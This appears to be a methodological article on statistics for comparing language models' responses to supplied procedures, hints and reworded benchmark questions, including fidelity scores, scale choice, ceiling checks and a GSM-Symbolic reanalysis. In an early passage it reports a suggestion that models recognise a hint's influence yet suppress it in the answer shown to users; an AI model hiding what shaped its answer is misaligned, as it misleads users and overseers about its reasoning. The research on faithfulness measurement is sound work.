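When given the correct logic skill, every model nearly always said it had used it. The formula turns GPT-5.4-nano's reliance rate of 56% into a score of 0.72 and Qwen-14B's 29% into 0.45, exactly matching the published scores. GPT-5.4-nano scored higher because the skill changed more of its answers. It did not report its use of the skill more accurately, since both models said "yes" every time.

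Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that many of their other conditions include changed answers without a claim of use. Even in those conditions, the score partly depends on how common changes and claims are. It is more informative to compare the rate of claimed use when the answer changed with the rate when it did not. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

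| Model and condition | Reliance rate | Fidelity score | Claims when answer changed | Claims when unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, correct | 56% | 0.72 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-7B, irrelevant | 44% | 0.53 | 68% | 70% |
| Qwen-14B, name swap | 31% | 0.45 | 74% | 70% |
| DSR1-14B, content swap | 32% | 0.37 | 36% | 27% |

DSR1-14B has the lowest fidelity score of the four models, but its claims are the most closely related to whether its answers changed. The 9-point gap could be due to chance. For the other three models, claims are almost unrelated to whether the answer changed.

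Young uses another score, the share of hint-influenced answers for which the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model doesn't score higher just by changing more answers, but accidental changes can lower its score. In the earlier example, suppose that Models A and B each mention the hint in 30 of their 60 moves to the hinted option, and only when it influenced them. Both score 50%. If we exclude the accidental moves, Model A scores 60% (30 of 50) and Model B scores 100% (30 of 30).

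Each model is also scored on a different set of questions, because the score includes only those where hints changed its answer. A model whose answers change only on very hard questions may explain those changes less fully. Researchers could check whether this affects the comparison by reporting scores on the questions where hints changed every model's answer, though there may be few of them.

The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on how acknowledgements are detected. In related work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three automatic classifiers gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their answer text. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it in what they show the user. A simpler explanation is that the answer text is often a short summary that leaves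 out most of the reasoning. Either way, a score based on one model's thinking is not comparable with a score based on another model's answer text.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

If an answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the material, not needed it, or considered and rejected it. Han and colleagues avoid part of this ambiguity by scoring only the cases in which the inserted reasoning argues against the model's own position. If the reasoning supports that position, the answer should stay the same whether or not the model paid attention to it.

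The restriction makes models harder to compare, because each model then has its own set of eligible problems. In RFEval, the eligible share ranged from 54% for MiMo-RL-Zero to 92% for Qwen3-8B. Reporting each model's result on the problems eligible for every model, next to its full result, shows whether the different problem sets affect the comparison.

When the prompt supplies a procedure, two conditions together can separate many of the cases: correct procedures on problems the model usually fails, and misleading procedures on problems it usually solves.

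| Explanation | Correct material, problems usually failed | Misleading material, problems usually solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the material | Errors remain | Right answers remain |
| Follows it, but didn't need the correct version | Errors, if there are any, turn right | Right answers turn wrong |
| Rejects bad material | Errors turn right | Right answers remain |

GPT-5-mini is a clear example of the second row. The misleading skill harmed its performance, which shows that it was sensitive to the text. Testing only the correct skill would have missed this, because the model did not need that skill on the logic problems and changed almost no answers.

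Qwen-14B fits the third row better because it gained almost as much with the misleading skill as with the correct one. However, it may have been unable to apply the false rule, rather than able to apply it but disregarding it.

GPT-4.1-mini can't be placed in any row. It solved 94% of the problems at baseline, and the correct skill changed 9% of its answers, the misleading skill 6% and the irrelevant skill 11%. It may have ignored all three, or it may have read them, not needed the correct one and rejected the other two. It fails more often on longer proofs, so testing it on those would leave more errors for the correct skill to fix. Testing it with an invented rule, such as the one for ◇, would show whether it can use supplied text at all. If it can, but the correct skill still doesn't fix its errors on the longer proofs, the most likely explanation is that it ignores advice when it has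 its own method.

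## Comparing accuracy changes from different starting levels

Models often start a comparison at different accuracies, and which one appears to gain more can then depend on the scale used to measure the change. Suppose a correct procedure raises model A's accuracy from 50% to 60% and model B's from 90% to 95%.

| Scale | Model A | Model B | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +10 | +5 | A |
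| Log-odds | +0.41 | +0.75 | B |
| Share of errors removed | 20% | 50% | B |

All of these figures are correct. They conflict because each scale rests on a different assumption about what it means for a prompt change to affect two models equally.

### What each scale assumes

Accuracy is $p_0$ at baseline and $p_1$ with the material. If the change is measured in percentage points, $p_1 - p_0$, two models respond equally when they gain the same number of right answers per 100 problems. This measure suits practical questions, such as how many more right answers a user will get. It is less suitable for comparing susceptibility, because a model that starts at 95% can't gain more than 5 points, however strongly it responds.

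The share of errors removed, or error reduction, is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

Under error reduction, two models respond equally if the material fixes the same share of each model's wrong answers. This suits correct material, which can raise accuracy only by fixing wrong answers, but it measures harm poorly. A model that falls from 99% to 98% has an error reduction of −100% because its errors doubled, even though it lost only one problem in a hundred. For misleading material, the corresponding measure is the share of right answers lost, $(p_0 - p_1)/p_0$.

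The odds of a right answer are $p/(1-p)$, so an accuracy of 50% means odds of 1 and 90% means odds of 9. The change in log-odds is

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

On the log-odds scale, two models respond equally if the material multiplies their odds by the same factor. In the example, it multiplies A's odds by 1.5 and B's by about 2.1. Log-odds treat gains and losses symmetrically and have no upper limit, so they are convenient when baselines vary widely. But a procedure or a hint may not multiply the odds by the same factor at every baseline.

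Log-odds are also unstable near 100%. In the skill study, GPT-5-mini's baseline accuracy rounds to 100%, and the misleading skill lowered it to 81%. The log-odds of exactly 100% are infinite, so analysts often add half a problem to both the right and the wrong counts. With that adjustment, the log-odds fall by 5.0 if the model solved all 300 problems at baseline and by 3.9 if it missed one, while accuracy falls by 19 points either way.

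All three scales describe a net change, so none separates repaired answers from spoiled ones. If the material repairs a share $r$ of a model's wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones, then

$$p_1 - p_0 = r(1-p_0) - s\,p_0$$

Suppose two models both repair wrong answers at a rate of $r$ = 30% and spoil correct ones at a rate of $s$ = 5%. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 12.5 points, and one that starts at 90% loses 1.5. The material seems to help one model and harm the other only because they start at different accuracies.

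Hu and colleagues published flip counts that allow this calculation for two models. The paraphrased skill raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 56 points and GPT-5.4-nano's by 47. It corrected about 79% of the mini model's wrong answers and 82% of the nano model's, and made about 7% of each model's right answers wrong. Most of the 9-point difference therefore comes from the mini model having more wrong answers to correct. Both shares include answers that changed by chance, so measuring them requires the same repeat runs as measuring a reliance rate.

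### Which differences survive a change of scale

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered an imaginary memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall falls further in one condition. The larger drop need not mean that people forget faster in that condition, because the probability of recall is only an indicator of the quality of the stored information, and the curve that connects the two is usually unknown. Of the four possible curves Loftus drew, two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it, and one reversed it.

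If researchers know only that the curve rises, they can safely interpret only crossover interactions. In these, either the condition has opposite effects on the two groups, or the group that scores higher in one condition scores lower in the other. Psychologists now call the others removable interactions, because some change of scale makes them disappear. An S-shaped curve has the same problem, because it is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. This matters for models because the curve relating log-odds to accuracy is S-shaped.

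*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) points out that a removable interaction can result when two additive effects are measured with a nonlinear indicator. For example, if a hint adds exactly 0.8 to every model's log-odds, a model at 50% rises to 69%, and a model at 90% rises to 95%. A researcher comparing the gains of 19 and 5 points might conclude that weak models depend more on hints. Likewise, two models that each gain 10 points from different baselines have not necessarily responded equally.

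A quick way to check for a crossover is to draw each model as a segment on the accuracy scale, from its baseline to its accuracy with the material. If the effects have opposite directions, the difference between them remains on every scale that keeps accuracies in the same order. If they have the same direction and one segment lies inside the other, the longer segment stays longer on every such scale. Otherwise, which change is larger depends on the scale. The table applies this check to results from the skill study.

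| Skill | First model | Second model | Does the difference survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | GPT-5.4-mini, 29% to 81% | Qwen-14B, 57% to 74% | Yes |
| Correct | GPT-5.4-mini, 29% to 81% | GPT-5.4-nano, 39% to 88% | No |
| Misleading | GPT-5-mini, 100% to 81% | Qwen-14B, 57% to 72% | Yes, opposite directions |

The check has three limits. It concerns true accuracies, so a crossover smaller than the noise is not evidence. It also assumes that the same curve links underlying skill to accuracy in both models, which is doubtful if one of them loses answers to formatting or has memorised some of the problems. In that case, only changes in opposite directions still rule out the scale as the explanation, because each model's accuracy still rises and falls with its own skill. Finally, different baselines can cause changes in opposite directions, as in the example with 30% of errors repaired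 and 5% of right answers spoiled. So a crossover can rule out the scale, but it doesn't show that the two models treat the material differently.

### When weaker models appear to lose more

Different baselines can also make a weak model look fragile. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tested 34 models on 130 demanding school and competition problems and 520 rewordings of them. The rewordings changed the story and variable names but kept the numbers and the answer. The paper describes the drops in accuracy as severe for smaller models. The table shows four of the models.

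| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4% | 63.8% | −11.5 | −0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6% | 91.2% | −3.5 | −0.53 |
| Claude Opus | 75.4% | 72.1% | −3.3 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.3% | 72.5% | −2.8 | −0.14 |

The 1.5B model's accuracy fell by over three times as many percentage points as Gemini's, but the two drops were almost the same in log-odds. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that the small model is more sensitive to wording.

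The other two rows are more informative because those models started at the same level as the 1.5B model. The 1.5B model lost more than either of them on any scale. Its size probably doesn't explain this, since Qwen3-4B-Thinking is also small and lost the least of the four. OpenMath-Nemotron's specialised mathematical training might be responsible, or the difference might be chance, because 130 problems are too few to establish a gap of 8 points. Gemini's log-odds loss is even less reliable, because Gemini missed only 7 of the original problems and one more miss would have reduced that loss by about a quarter.

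### How much the available room explains

In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, both since superseded, on 100 problems from each of four sets: AIME, MATH-500, GSM-Hard (word problems with awkward numbers) and UniADILR (logical inference). In one condition, the prompt included the correct answer and attributed it to a respected professor. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that correct hints help most where baseline accuracy is low.

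The table is sorted by baseline accuracy. The published accuracies leave out answers in the wrong format, so the last column shows the share of errors removed, recalculated with those answers counted as wrong.

| Problems and model | Accuracy without and with hint | Gain in points | Errors removed | Errors removed, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4o | 17.5%, 47.9% | 30.4 | 37% | 35% |
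| UniADILR, GPT-4o | 34.4%, 54.1% | 19.6 | 30% | 32% |
| UniADILR, Gemini | 41.3%, 77.3% | 36.0 | 61% | 60% |
| GSM-Hard, GPT-4o | 67.7%, 74.0% | 6.3 | 20% | 21% |
| GSM-Hard, Gemini | 68.0%, 89.4% | 21.3 | 67% | 53% |
| AIME, Gemini | 68.5%, 94.4% | 25.9 | 82% | 34% |
| MATH-500, GPT-4o | 78.6%, 86.0% | 7.4 | 35% | 39% |
| MATH-500, Gemini | 92.5%, 96.7% | 4.3 | 57% | 21% |

The gain in points tends to shrink as the baseline rises, but the share of errors removed, calculated from the published accuracies, shows no such trend within either model. Gemini gained only 4 points on MATH-500, but that was more than half of what it could gain. The room left for improvement therefore explains most of the pattern across problem sets. Error reduction is a sensible scale here because a model that always copied the hint would reach 100% from any baseline.

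Room for improvement does not explain the difference between the models on GSM-Hard, where they started at nearly the same accuracy. Counting all 100 problems, GPT-4o went from 67 right answers to 74 and Gemini from 66 to 84. GPT-4o's range lies inside Gemini's, so Gemini gained more on every scale. The same was true when the prompt presented the answer as leaked data or as a sum to work out. When the professor's answer was wrong, Gemini fell to 40 while GPT-4o rose to 72, though GPT-4o's rise of 5 could be chance.

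The AIME results show that the handling of missing answers can matter as much as the choice of scale. GPT-4o gained slightly more points with the hint, but the hint appears to have removed more than twice as large a share of Gemini's errors. However, 27 of Gemini's 100 baseline outputs had the wrong format, as did 29 with the hint. If these count as wrong, the hint removed 34% of Gemini's errors and 35% of GPT-4o's, so the two models look about equally susceptible. Before choosing a scale, researchers need to decide whether an unreadable output counts as an error that the hint could have fixed.

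### A ceiling check on 46 models

With many models, researchers can test whether a ceiling produces an interaction by removing the models that reach it. Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (October 2026) did this for a difference between languages in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, but the method also works for a difference between prompt conditions. They used 100 school-level word problems as templates in 15 languages, with 20 versions of each template that change details such as names and numbers. They tested 35 open models and counted 11 of them twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off, for a total of 46.

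They wanted to know whether a larger model loses less accuracy in languages with little training data. They measured the available data by the number of pages in each language in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their statistical model predicts the log-odds of a right answer. For a model of average size, about 7B parameters, the log-odds were 0.77 higher in a language with seven times as many pages. The interaction between model size and page count was −0.265, so this advantage shrank to about 0.51 for a model 3.6 times as large.

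The answer depends heavily on the scale used. The table compares English with the other 14 languages, using the published averages for one family, Qwen2.5. The log-odds calculated from these averages only approximate the full statistical model's estimates.

| Size | English | Other languages | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 38.6% | 3.0% | 35.7 | 3.0 |
| 1.5B | 56.0% | 17.0% | 39.0 | 1.8 |
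| 3B | 81.5% | 50.7% | 30.8 | 1.5 |
| 7B | 92.1% | 72.3% | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| 14B | 95.0% | 83.8% | 11.1 | 1.3 |
| 32B | 97.4% | 88.5% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 72B | 97.5% | 90.7% | 6.8 | 1.4 |

From 3B to 72B, the gap in points falls by more than three-quarters, while the gap in log-odds hardly changes. Below 3B, the gap in log-odds halves, but the gap in points changes little because the smallest model's accuracy is close to zero in most languages.

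Even in log-odds, a ceiling on accuracy can make larger models look less sensitive to language. Suppose that careless slips and ambiguous questions keep every model below 98%, and that without this limit the language difference would be 1.0 in log-odds for every model. A weak model might score 72% and 49%, a difference of 0.97, while a very strong one might score 97.3% and 96.2%, a difference of only 0.36.

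Enevoldsen and colleagues checked for this in four steps:

1. They counted how many combinations of one model and one language, or cells, exceeded 90% accuracy. It was a quarter of them.
2. They removed every model that scored 95% or more in English and fitted the same statistical model again.
3. They repeated this with a limit of 90%, which left no cell above 90%.
4. For comparison, they kept all models with any usable data and removed only the individual cells above 90%.

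| Data kept | Models | Cells above 90% | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 46 | 171 | −0.265 |
| Models below 95% in English | 29 | 12 | −0.205 |
| Models below 90% in English | 20 | 0 | −0.188 |
| Cells at or below 90% | 45 | 0 | −0.245 |

The estimate shrank but remained clearly different from zero (p = 0.000014 with 20 models). Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that the ceiling inflated the original figure by a quarter to a third and that the rest is a real effect. They give little weight to the last row because it selects data by outcome, which is another form of the screening trap. This selection removes a strong model's best languages and keeps its worst.

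Their main check has a milder version of the same weakness. English is the language with the most data, so the limit removes large models that are good at English and keeps the few that are unusually bad at it. Only three of the remaining 20 models have more than 10B parameters. The largest, Apertus-70B, scored 23% in English and averaged 58% in the other languages, the opposite of the usual gap. The next largest, EuroLLM-22B, had a gap of only 13 points. Both families were trained on much less English than the OLMo models, which are also in the sample. The analysis allows families to differ in overall ability but not in how much they depend on a language's resources, so the training mix could produce part of the remaining interaction.

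The check also does not test the choice of scale. Most models do better in languages with more data, and larger models usually do better in any language, so the interaction is the kind that a change of scale can remove. It remains in log-odds without the ceiling, but it might disappear on another reasonable scale.

### Baselines below chance

GPT-5.4-mini's baseline of 29% in the skill study is so far below the 50% expected from guessing that something systematic must have led it to wrong answers. If it solved a share $k$ of the problems, was misled on a share $t$ and guessed the rest, its accuracy was

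$$k + \frac{1-k-t}{2} = 0.29$$

which gives $t - k = 0.42$. The model was therefore misled on at least 42% of the problems, and on more if it also solved some.

This changes how to interpret the mini model's 52-point gain with the correct skill. The first 21 points only bring it up to chance, and a text that stopped the systematic error without teaching the model anything could achieve that. The other 31 points require the model to answer correctly more often than it would by guessing. GPT-5.4-nano gained 49 points, 11 up to chance and 38 above it. The mini model gained more in points, but the nano model gained slightly more in log-odds (2.4 against 2.3) and removed more of its errors (80% against 73%). Neither model's range from starting to final accuracy contains the other's, so we can't tell from these data which model the skill helped more.

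Splitting the gain at 50% is only descriptive, because a procedure that forbids reasoning backwards might stop the error and supply the right route in a single step. Running the same long proofs without the misleading side chains would help to separate these effects. If GPT-5.4-mini then did well without the skill, the skill's main value would be helping the model avoid the side chains.

Accuracy on each answer label is also worth reporting when a baseline is this low. At baseline, GPT-5.4-nano answered "false" on 258 of the 300 problems. It got 113 of the 150 false statements right but only 5 of the 150 true ones. GPT-5.4-mini was less one-sided and answered "false" on 182. Their average accuracies, 39% for nano and 29% for mini, don't show that the two models failed in different ways. A skill could raise both averages by correcting different mistakes in each model.

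### What to report

A comparison of accuracy changes should include:

- **Raw accuracy in both conditions for every model.** With the number of problems and the share of unreadable answers, this lets readers calculate any other scale and see whether the segments are nested.
- **The change on two scales, chosen in advance.** Points are the obvious first choice. Error reduction is a good second one for correct material, the share of right answers lost for misleading material, and log-odds for baselines well away from 0% and 100%.
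- **A separate comparison of models with overlapping baselines.** This depends least on the scale, although it may leave out most of the models.

In the skill study, Qwen-14B and GPT-4.1-nano started at similar accuracies, 57% and 58%. The correct, paraphrased, misleading and renamed skills raised Qwen-14B's accuracy by 14 to 17 points, while GPT-4.1-nano's changed by −1 to +2 points. Because the models started so close together, this difference remains whichever scale is used.

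When few models have similar starting accuracy, a difficulty ladder can provide more matches by testing each model at several levels of difficulty. Researchers should choose the matches from a separate baseline run to avoid the screening trap. If two models' starting accuracies never overlap and the choice of scale changes which one gained more, the report should give both results and leave the ranking open.

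## Testing whether two models differ

An accuracy change measured on a few hundred problems is an estimate, and so is the difference between two models' changes. The first step in testing that difference is to work out how much chance could have affected each model's result.

### One model in two conditions

A paired table groups the problems by their results in both conditions. This one covers GPT-5.4-nano with the paraphrased skill and uses the flip counts and baseline answers that Hu and colleagues report.

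| | Right with paraphrase | Wrong with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | 110 | 8 |
| Wrong at baseline | 150 | 32 |

The 142 problems with the same result both times can't show whether accuracy rose or fell. McNemar's test, the standard test for such a table, therefore uses only the 158 flips. If the paraphrase made no difference to accuracy, each flip would be as likely to be helpful as harmful, like a coin toss. With $h$ helpful and $b$ harmful flips, the test statistic is

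$$\frac{(h-b)^2}{h+b} = \frac{142^2}{158} \approx 128$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. With few flips, it is better to calculate the exact coin-toss probability, as Hu and colleagues did.

The test shows whether accuracy changed, but not by how much. For that, the accuracy change needs a standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{h+b}{N} - \Big(\frac{h-b}{N}\Big)^2}$$

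GPT-5.4-nano's gain of 47.3 points has a standard error of 3.2. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the gain is 47 points, plus or minus about 6.

### Why two separate tests are not enough

Suppose a small and a large model each answer 200 problems with and without a procedure.

| | Helpful | Harmful | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 24 | 10 | +7 points | 0.02 |
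| Large model | 14 | 8 | +3 points | 0.29 |

The two changes differ by only 4 points, and if they are unrelated across problems, the 95% interval for that difference runs from −3 to +11. The data are therefore compatible with the procedure helping the large model more, and they don't show that it helps only the small one. A change can be significant for one model and not the other simply because the two results fall on either side of an arbitrary significance threshold.

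The opposite mistake is to assume that two highly significant results are similar. In the skill study, the two GPT-5.4 models happen to differ by 23 problems out of 300 under both the name swap and the content swap.

| Condition | Nano | Mini | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | +42.7 | +50.3 | 7.7 in favour of mini | −0.9 to +16.2 |
| Content swap | +6.7 | −1.0 | 7.7 in favour of nano | +2.1 to +13.2 |

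The content swap caused far fewer flips, so the same gap is easier to distinguish from noise. These intervals again assume that the two models' changes are unrelated across problems, which may be wrong because the same problems were probably hard for both models.

### Testing the double difference directly

A direct test avoids this assumption by calculating the double difference $D$, model A's accuracy change minus model B's, from the same problems for both models. A bootstrap then estimates how much $D$ would vary with other problems of the same kind:

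1. Make one row for each problem, with both models' results in both conditions. Include every repeated run.
2. Draw as many rows as there are problems, at random and with replacement, so that some problems appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate $D$ from the drawn rows.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the values form the confidence interval.

Drawing whole rows preserves the correlation between the two models' changes. If each model's changes have a variance of 0.3 per problem and the two models' changes have a correlation of 0.5 across problems, $D$ has a variance of 0.3 per problem. Drawing each model's results separately would ignore the correlation and double the estimated variance to 0.6. The same resampling works for error reduction or log-odds if step 3 calculates that measure instead.

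When several problems are versions of one original, the original is the unit to sample. A model is likely to get ten rewordings of one problem all right or all wrong, so treating them as ten separate problems makes the confidence interval too narrow.

### When every condition shares one baseline

In the skill study, all six of a model's accuracy changes share a single no-skill run as their baseline. If the model happened to score 3 points lower than usual in that run, all six changes would be 3 points too high. One unlucky run could therefore make all six changes positive, which would look like six separate confirmations of a benefit. If the noise is independent across runs and has the same variance in each, the noise in any two of these changes has a correlation of 0.5.

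A baseline that is off by chance also distorts comparisons between models, because it makes one model look more responsive than another to every kind of text, including irrelevant text.

Comparing two skill conditions directly removes the baseline. GPT-5.4-nano scored 88% with the correct skill and 46% with the content swap, a difference of 42 points. GPT-5.4-mini scored 81% and 28%, a difference of 53 points. The 11-point gap between these differences can't come from either model's baseline, but it may still be due to chance. Testing that requires the flips between the two skill conditions, and Hu and colleagues tabulate only flips against the baseline. The comparison also shows only whether this procedure helps more than another one.

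If the goal is to measure the benefit over no material, the baseline should have more runs than each of the other conditions. For a fixed total number of equally noisy runs, the best multiple is the square root of the number of other conditions. With six other conditions, the baseline should have about 2.4 times as many runs as each of them.

### How many problems a comparison needs

The necessary number of problems depends on the smallest change worth detecting, $\delta$, and on the share of answers that flip between right and wrong, $f$. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true change of that size, it is approximately

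$$N = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{f - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

To detect a 5-point change, a study needs about 930 problems if 30% of answers flip and about 310 if 10% do. The same test set therefore has more power for models whose answers flip less often. The table applies the formula to the 300 logic problems, using the published reliance rates for the correct skill.

| Model | Answers that flip | Smallest change detectable with 80% power |
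|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 9% | 4.8 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 19% | 7.0 points |
| Qwen-14B | 29% | 8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 38% | 9.8 points |

A true gain of 6 points would probably be significant for GPT-4.1-mini but not for GPT-4.1-nano, which is another reason not to compare models by counting significant results.

The double difference requires more problems because it contains the noise of both models. Suppose 30% of one model's answers flip and 10% of the other's, and only the first model's accuracy changes, by 5 points. If the two models' changes are unrelated, detecting that difference takes about 1,250 problems. It takes about 1,880 if 30% of each model's answers flip.

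Running each problem several times can reduce these numbers, depending on why answers flip. With $K$ runs per condition, the variance of the accuracy change is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\omega^2 + \frac{s_0^2 + s_c^2}{K}\Big)$$

Here $s_0^2$ and $s_c^2$ are the average variances between repeated runs of the same problem, at baseline and with the material. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the material's true effect varies from problem to problem. Repeating runs shrinks only the run-to-run part of the variance. The table gives the number of problems needed to detect a 5-point change for two models whose answers flip 30% of the time.

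| Why answers flip | 1 run | 4 runs | 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly random variation ($\omega^2$ = 0.0175) | 930 | 270 | 110 |
| Stable effects that differ between problems ($\omega^2$ = 0.2975) | 930 | 930 | 930 |

For the first model, four runs of 270 problems are about as informative as one run of 930, though they take slightly more computation. For the second, repeats add nothing because the model gives the same answer to each problem every time. A pilot with two runs per condition on a separate set of problems shows whether a model's answers vary enough for repeats to help. Even with many runs, 110 problems may cover too few kinds of problem, and more runs can't make up for testing too few models.

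### GSM-Symbolic and its reanalysis

A dispute over one well-known benchmark shows how much these choices matter. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the grade-school math set GSM8K into templates whose names and numbers could change. They generated 50 versions of each template, or 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models. They reported that all models performed worse on the new versions, and hypothesized that current language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

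Their results table doesn't quite support the word "all", because three models scored higher on the new versions. The largest rise, from 61.0% to 74.6% for Llama3-8B, is probably a mistake. Five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, including the two Llama models, have identical averages and standard deviations on the new questions, which looks like a copying error.

#### What the first test assumed

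Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the 5,000 questions into 50 sets, each containing one version of every template. They tested whether the average score on the 50 sets differed from the score on the 100 original questions. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, scored 88% on the originals and averaged 82.1% on the new sets, with a standard deviation of 3.38 points between sets. With 50 sets, the standard error of that average is 0.48 points, so the drop of 5.9 points is more than 12 standard errors.

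This calculation treats 88% as exact, but the original questions are another set of 100, and the score on a single set typically differs from the average by 3.4 points. By that measure, 88% is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance roughly one time in twelve.

The same 100 originals also served as the baseline for every model. If they happen to be slightly easier than a typical new version, all the models will seem to get worse. Drops across many models are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent drops would be.

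#### The first regression

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models on both sets of questions. For each model, they fitted a mixed logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a right answer. For version $j$ of template $i$, the formula is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})_{ij}}{1 - P(\text{right})_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{ij} + u_i$$

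$V_{ij}$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, so $\beta_1$ is the effect of changing the names and numbers. The random intercept $u_i$ is the difficulty of the template, which the original and its 50 versions share. The regression assumes that these difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates its width. It is called "mixed" because it combines a fixed effect, $\beta_1$, with random ones.

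Without $u_i$, the regression would wrongly treat the 5,000 new questions as independent evidence. For Gemma-2-27B, 56% of the templates gave the same result on every version, including the original.

The formula still assumes that new names and numbers change the log-odds equally on every template. Długosz and colleagues first used standard errors from a single fit, then estimated the uncertainty by randomly resampling whole templates 2,000 times, which allows the effect to differ between templates. The two methods disagreed about significance in 14 of 132 cases, and in 11 of those the effect was significant only under the single fit.

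The estimates are odds ratios. Phi-2's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, and its odds ratio of 0.23 means that on a given template, the odds of a right answer were about a quarter as high for the new versions. The odds calculated from the two averages fall only to 0.44 of their original value, because the averages include templates that the model nearly always gets right or wrong, so an odds ratio from a mixed regression isn't directly comparable with one calculated from average accuracies.

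Eight of the 20 models changed significantly, and Długosz and colleagues conclude that the effect is much less common than the original paper implied. This repeats the mistake of comparing significance. Llama-3-8B lost 7.6 points and counts as affected (p = 0.026), while its instruction-tuned version lost 7.1 points and doesn't (p = 0.078). Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, by an average of 5.3 points across all 20, and with only 100 templates many real drops of that size would not be significant. The evidence of an effect is weak for most individual models, but the reanalysis doesn't show that they were unaffected.

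#### Larger numbers

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. A model might therefore do worse because the arithmetic was harder. They measured each question's number load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in digits:

$$\gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n$$

A question containing 5 and 40 has a load of 2.3, and one containing 20 and 300 has a load of 3.8. Their second regression adds this load, with its average subtracted:

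$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})_{ij}}{1 - P(\text{right})_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{ij} + \beta_2(\gamma_{ij} - \bar\gamma) + u_i$$

Now $\beta_2$ is the effect of larger numbers, and $\beta_1$ compares original and new questions with the same number load. The table gives the odds ratios for the new versions in the eight models.

| Model | First regression | p | With number load | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
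| Phi-2 | 0.23 | <0.001 | 0.31 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.42 | 0.030 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.58 | 0.133 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 0.207 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.43 | 0.024 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47 | 0.042 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.45 | 0.013 |

After the correction, four of the eight effects are no longer significant, and Długosz and colleagues attribute their earlier significance to larger numbers. That is convincing for Phi-3.5-mini, where the correction removes about half of the effect in log-odds. But for Gemma-2B it removes only about a fifth, so an effect can lose significance without shrinking much. Phi-2's effect shrinks by about the same share but stays significant because it was so large to begin with.

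Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that the new questions had more three-digit answers, but argued that the models could handle the arithmetic. Equations written by a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters were correct 98.3% of the time on the new questions and 98.9% on GSM8K. The reanalysis is consistent with their argument for a model of that size, since number load had no clear effect on Gemma-2-9B.

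Changing the worked examples in the prompt provides further evidence about Phi-2. When the examples set out the given quantities in a fixed structure, its accuracy fell by 17.0 points on the new versions. When Phi-2 instead wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, accuracy rose by 3.6 points with one format and fell by 2.2 with another, neither a significant change. This fits an arithmetic weakness, although writing a program also changes how the model sets out the problem. Five of the other seven models had no significant drop with any of the four alternative prompts.

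#### The original authors' answer

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in 2025 that the test should treat both sets of questions as samples. In a later version of their own paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under those assumptions, but they reject the underlying idea that a model has a fixed probability of answering each question correctly. They argue that a student who truly understands a question should solve it whatever the characters are called. A model that truly reasons should therefore solve either the original and every renamed version or none of them, and Gemma-2-9B did not do this.

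This is a reasonable argument about consistency. If a model solves a problem about one person and fails the same problem about another, its method is unreliable, whether or not its average accuracy changes. But the argument doesn't support the claim that models do worse on new versions than on the originals, which is the part that suggests memorisation. That claim is about a difference between averages, so it needs a test that accounts for the small number of original questions.

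All the models in the reanalysis have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so neither paper shows how current models respond to new names and numbers.

### A regression for several models and families

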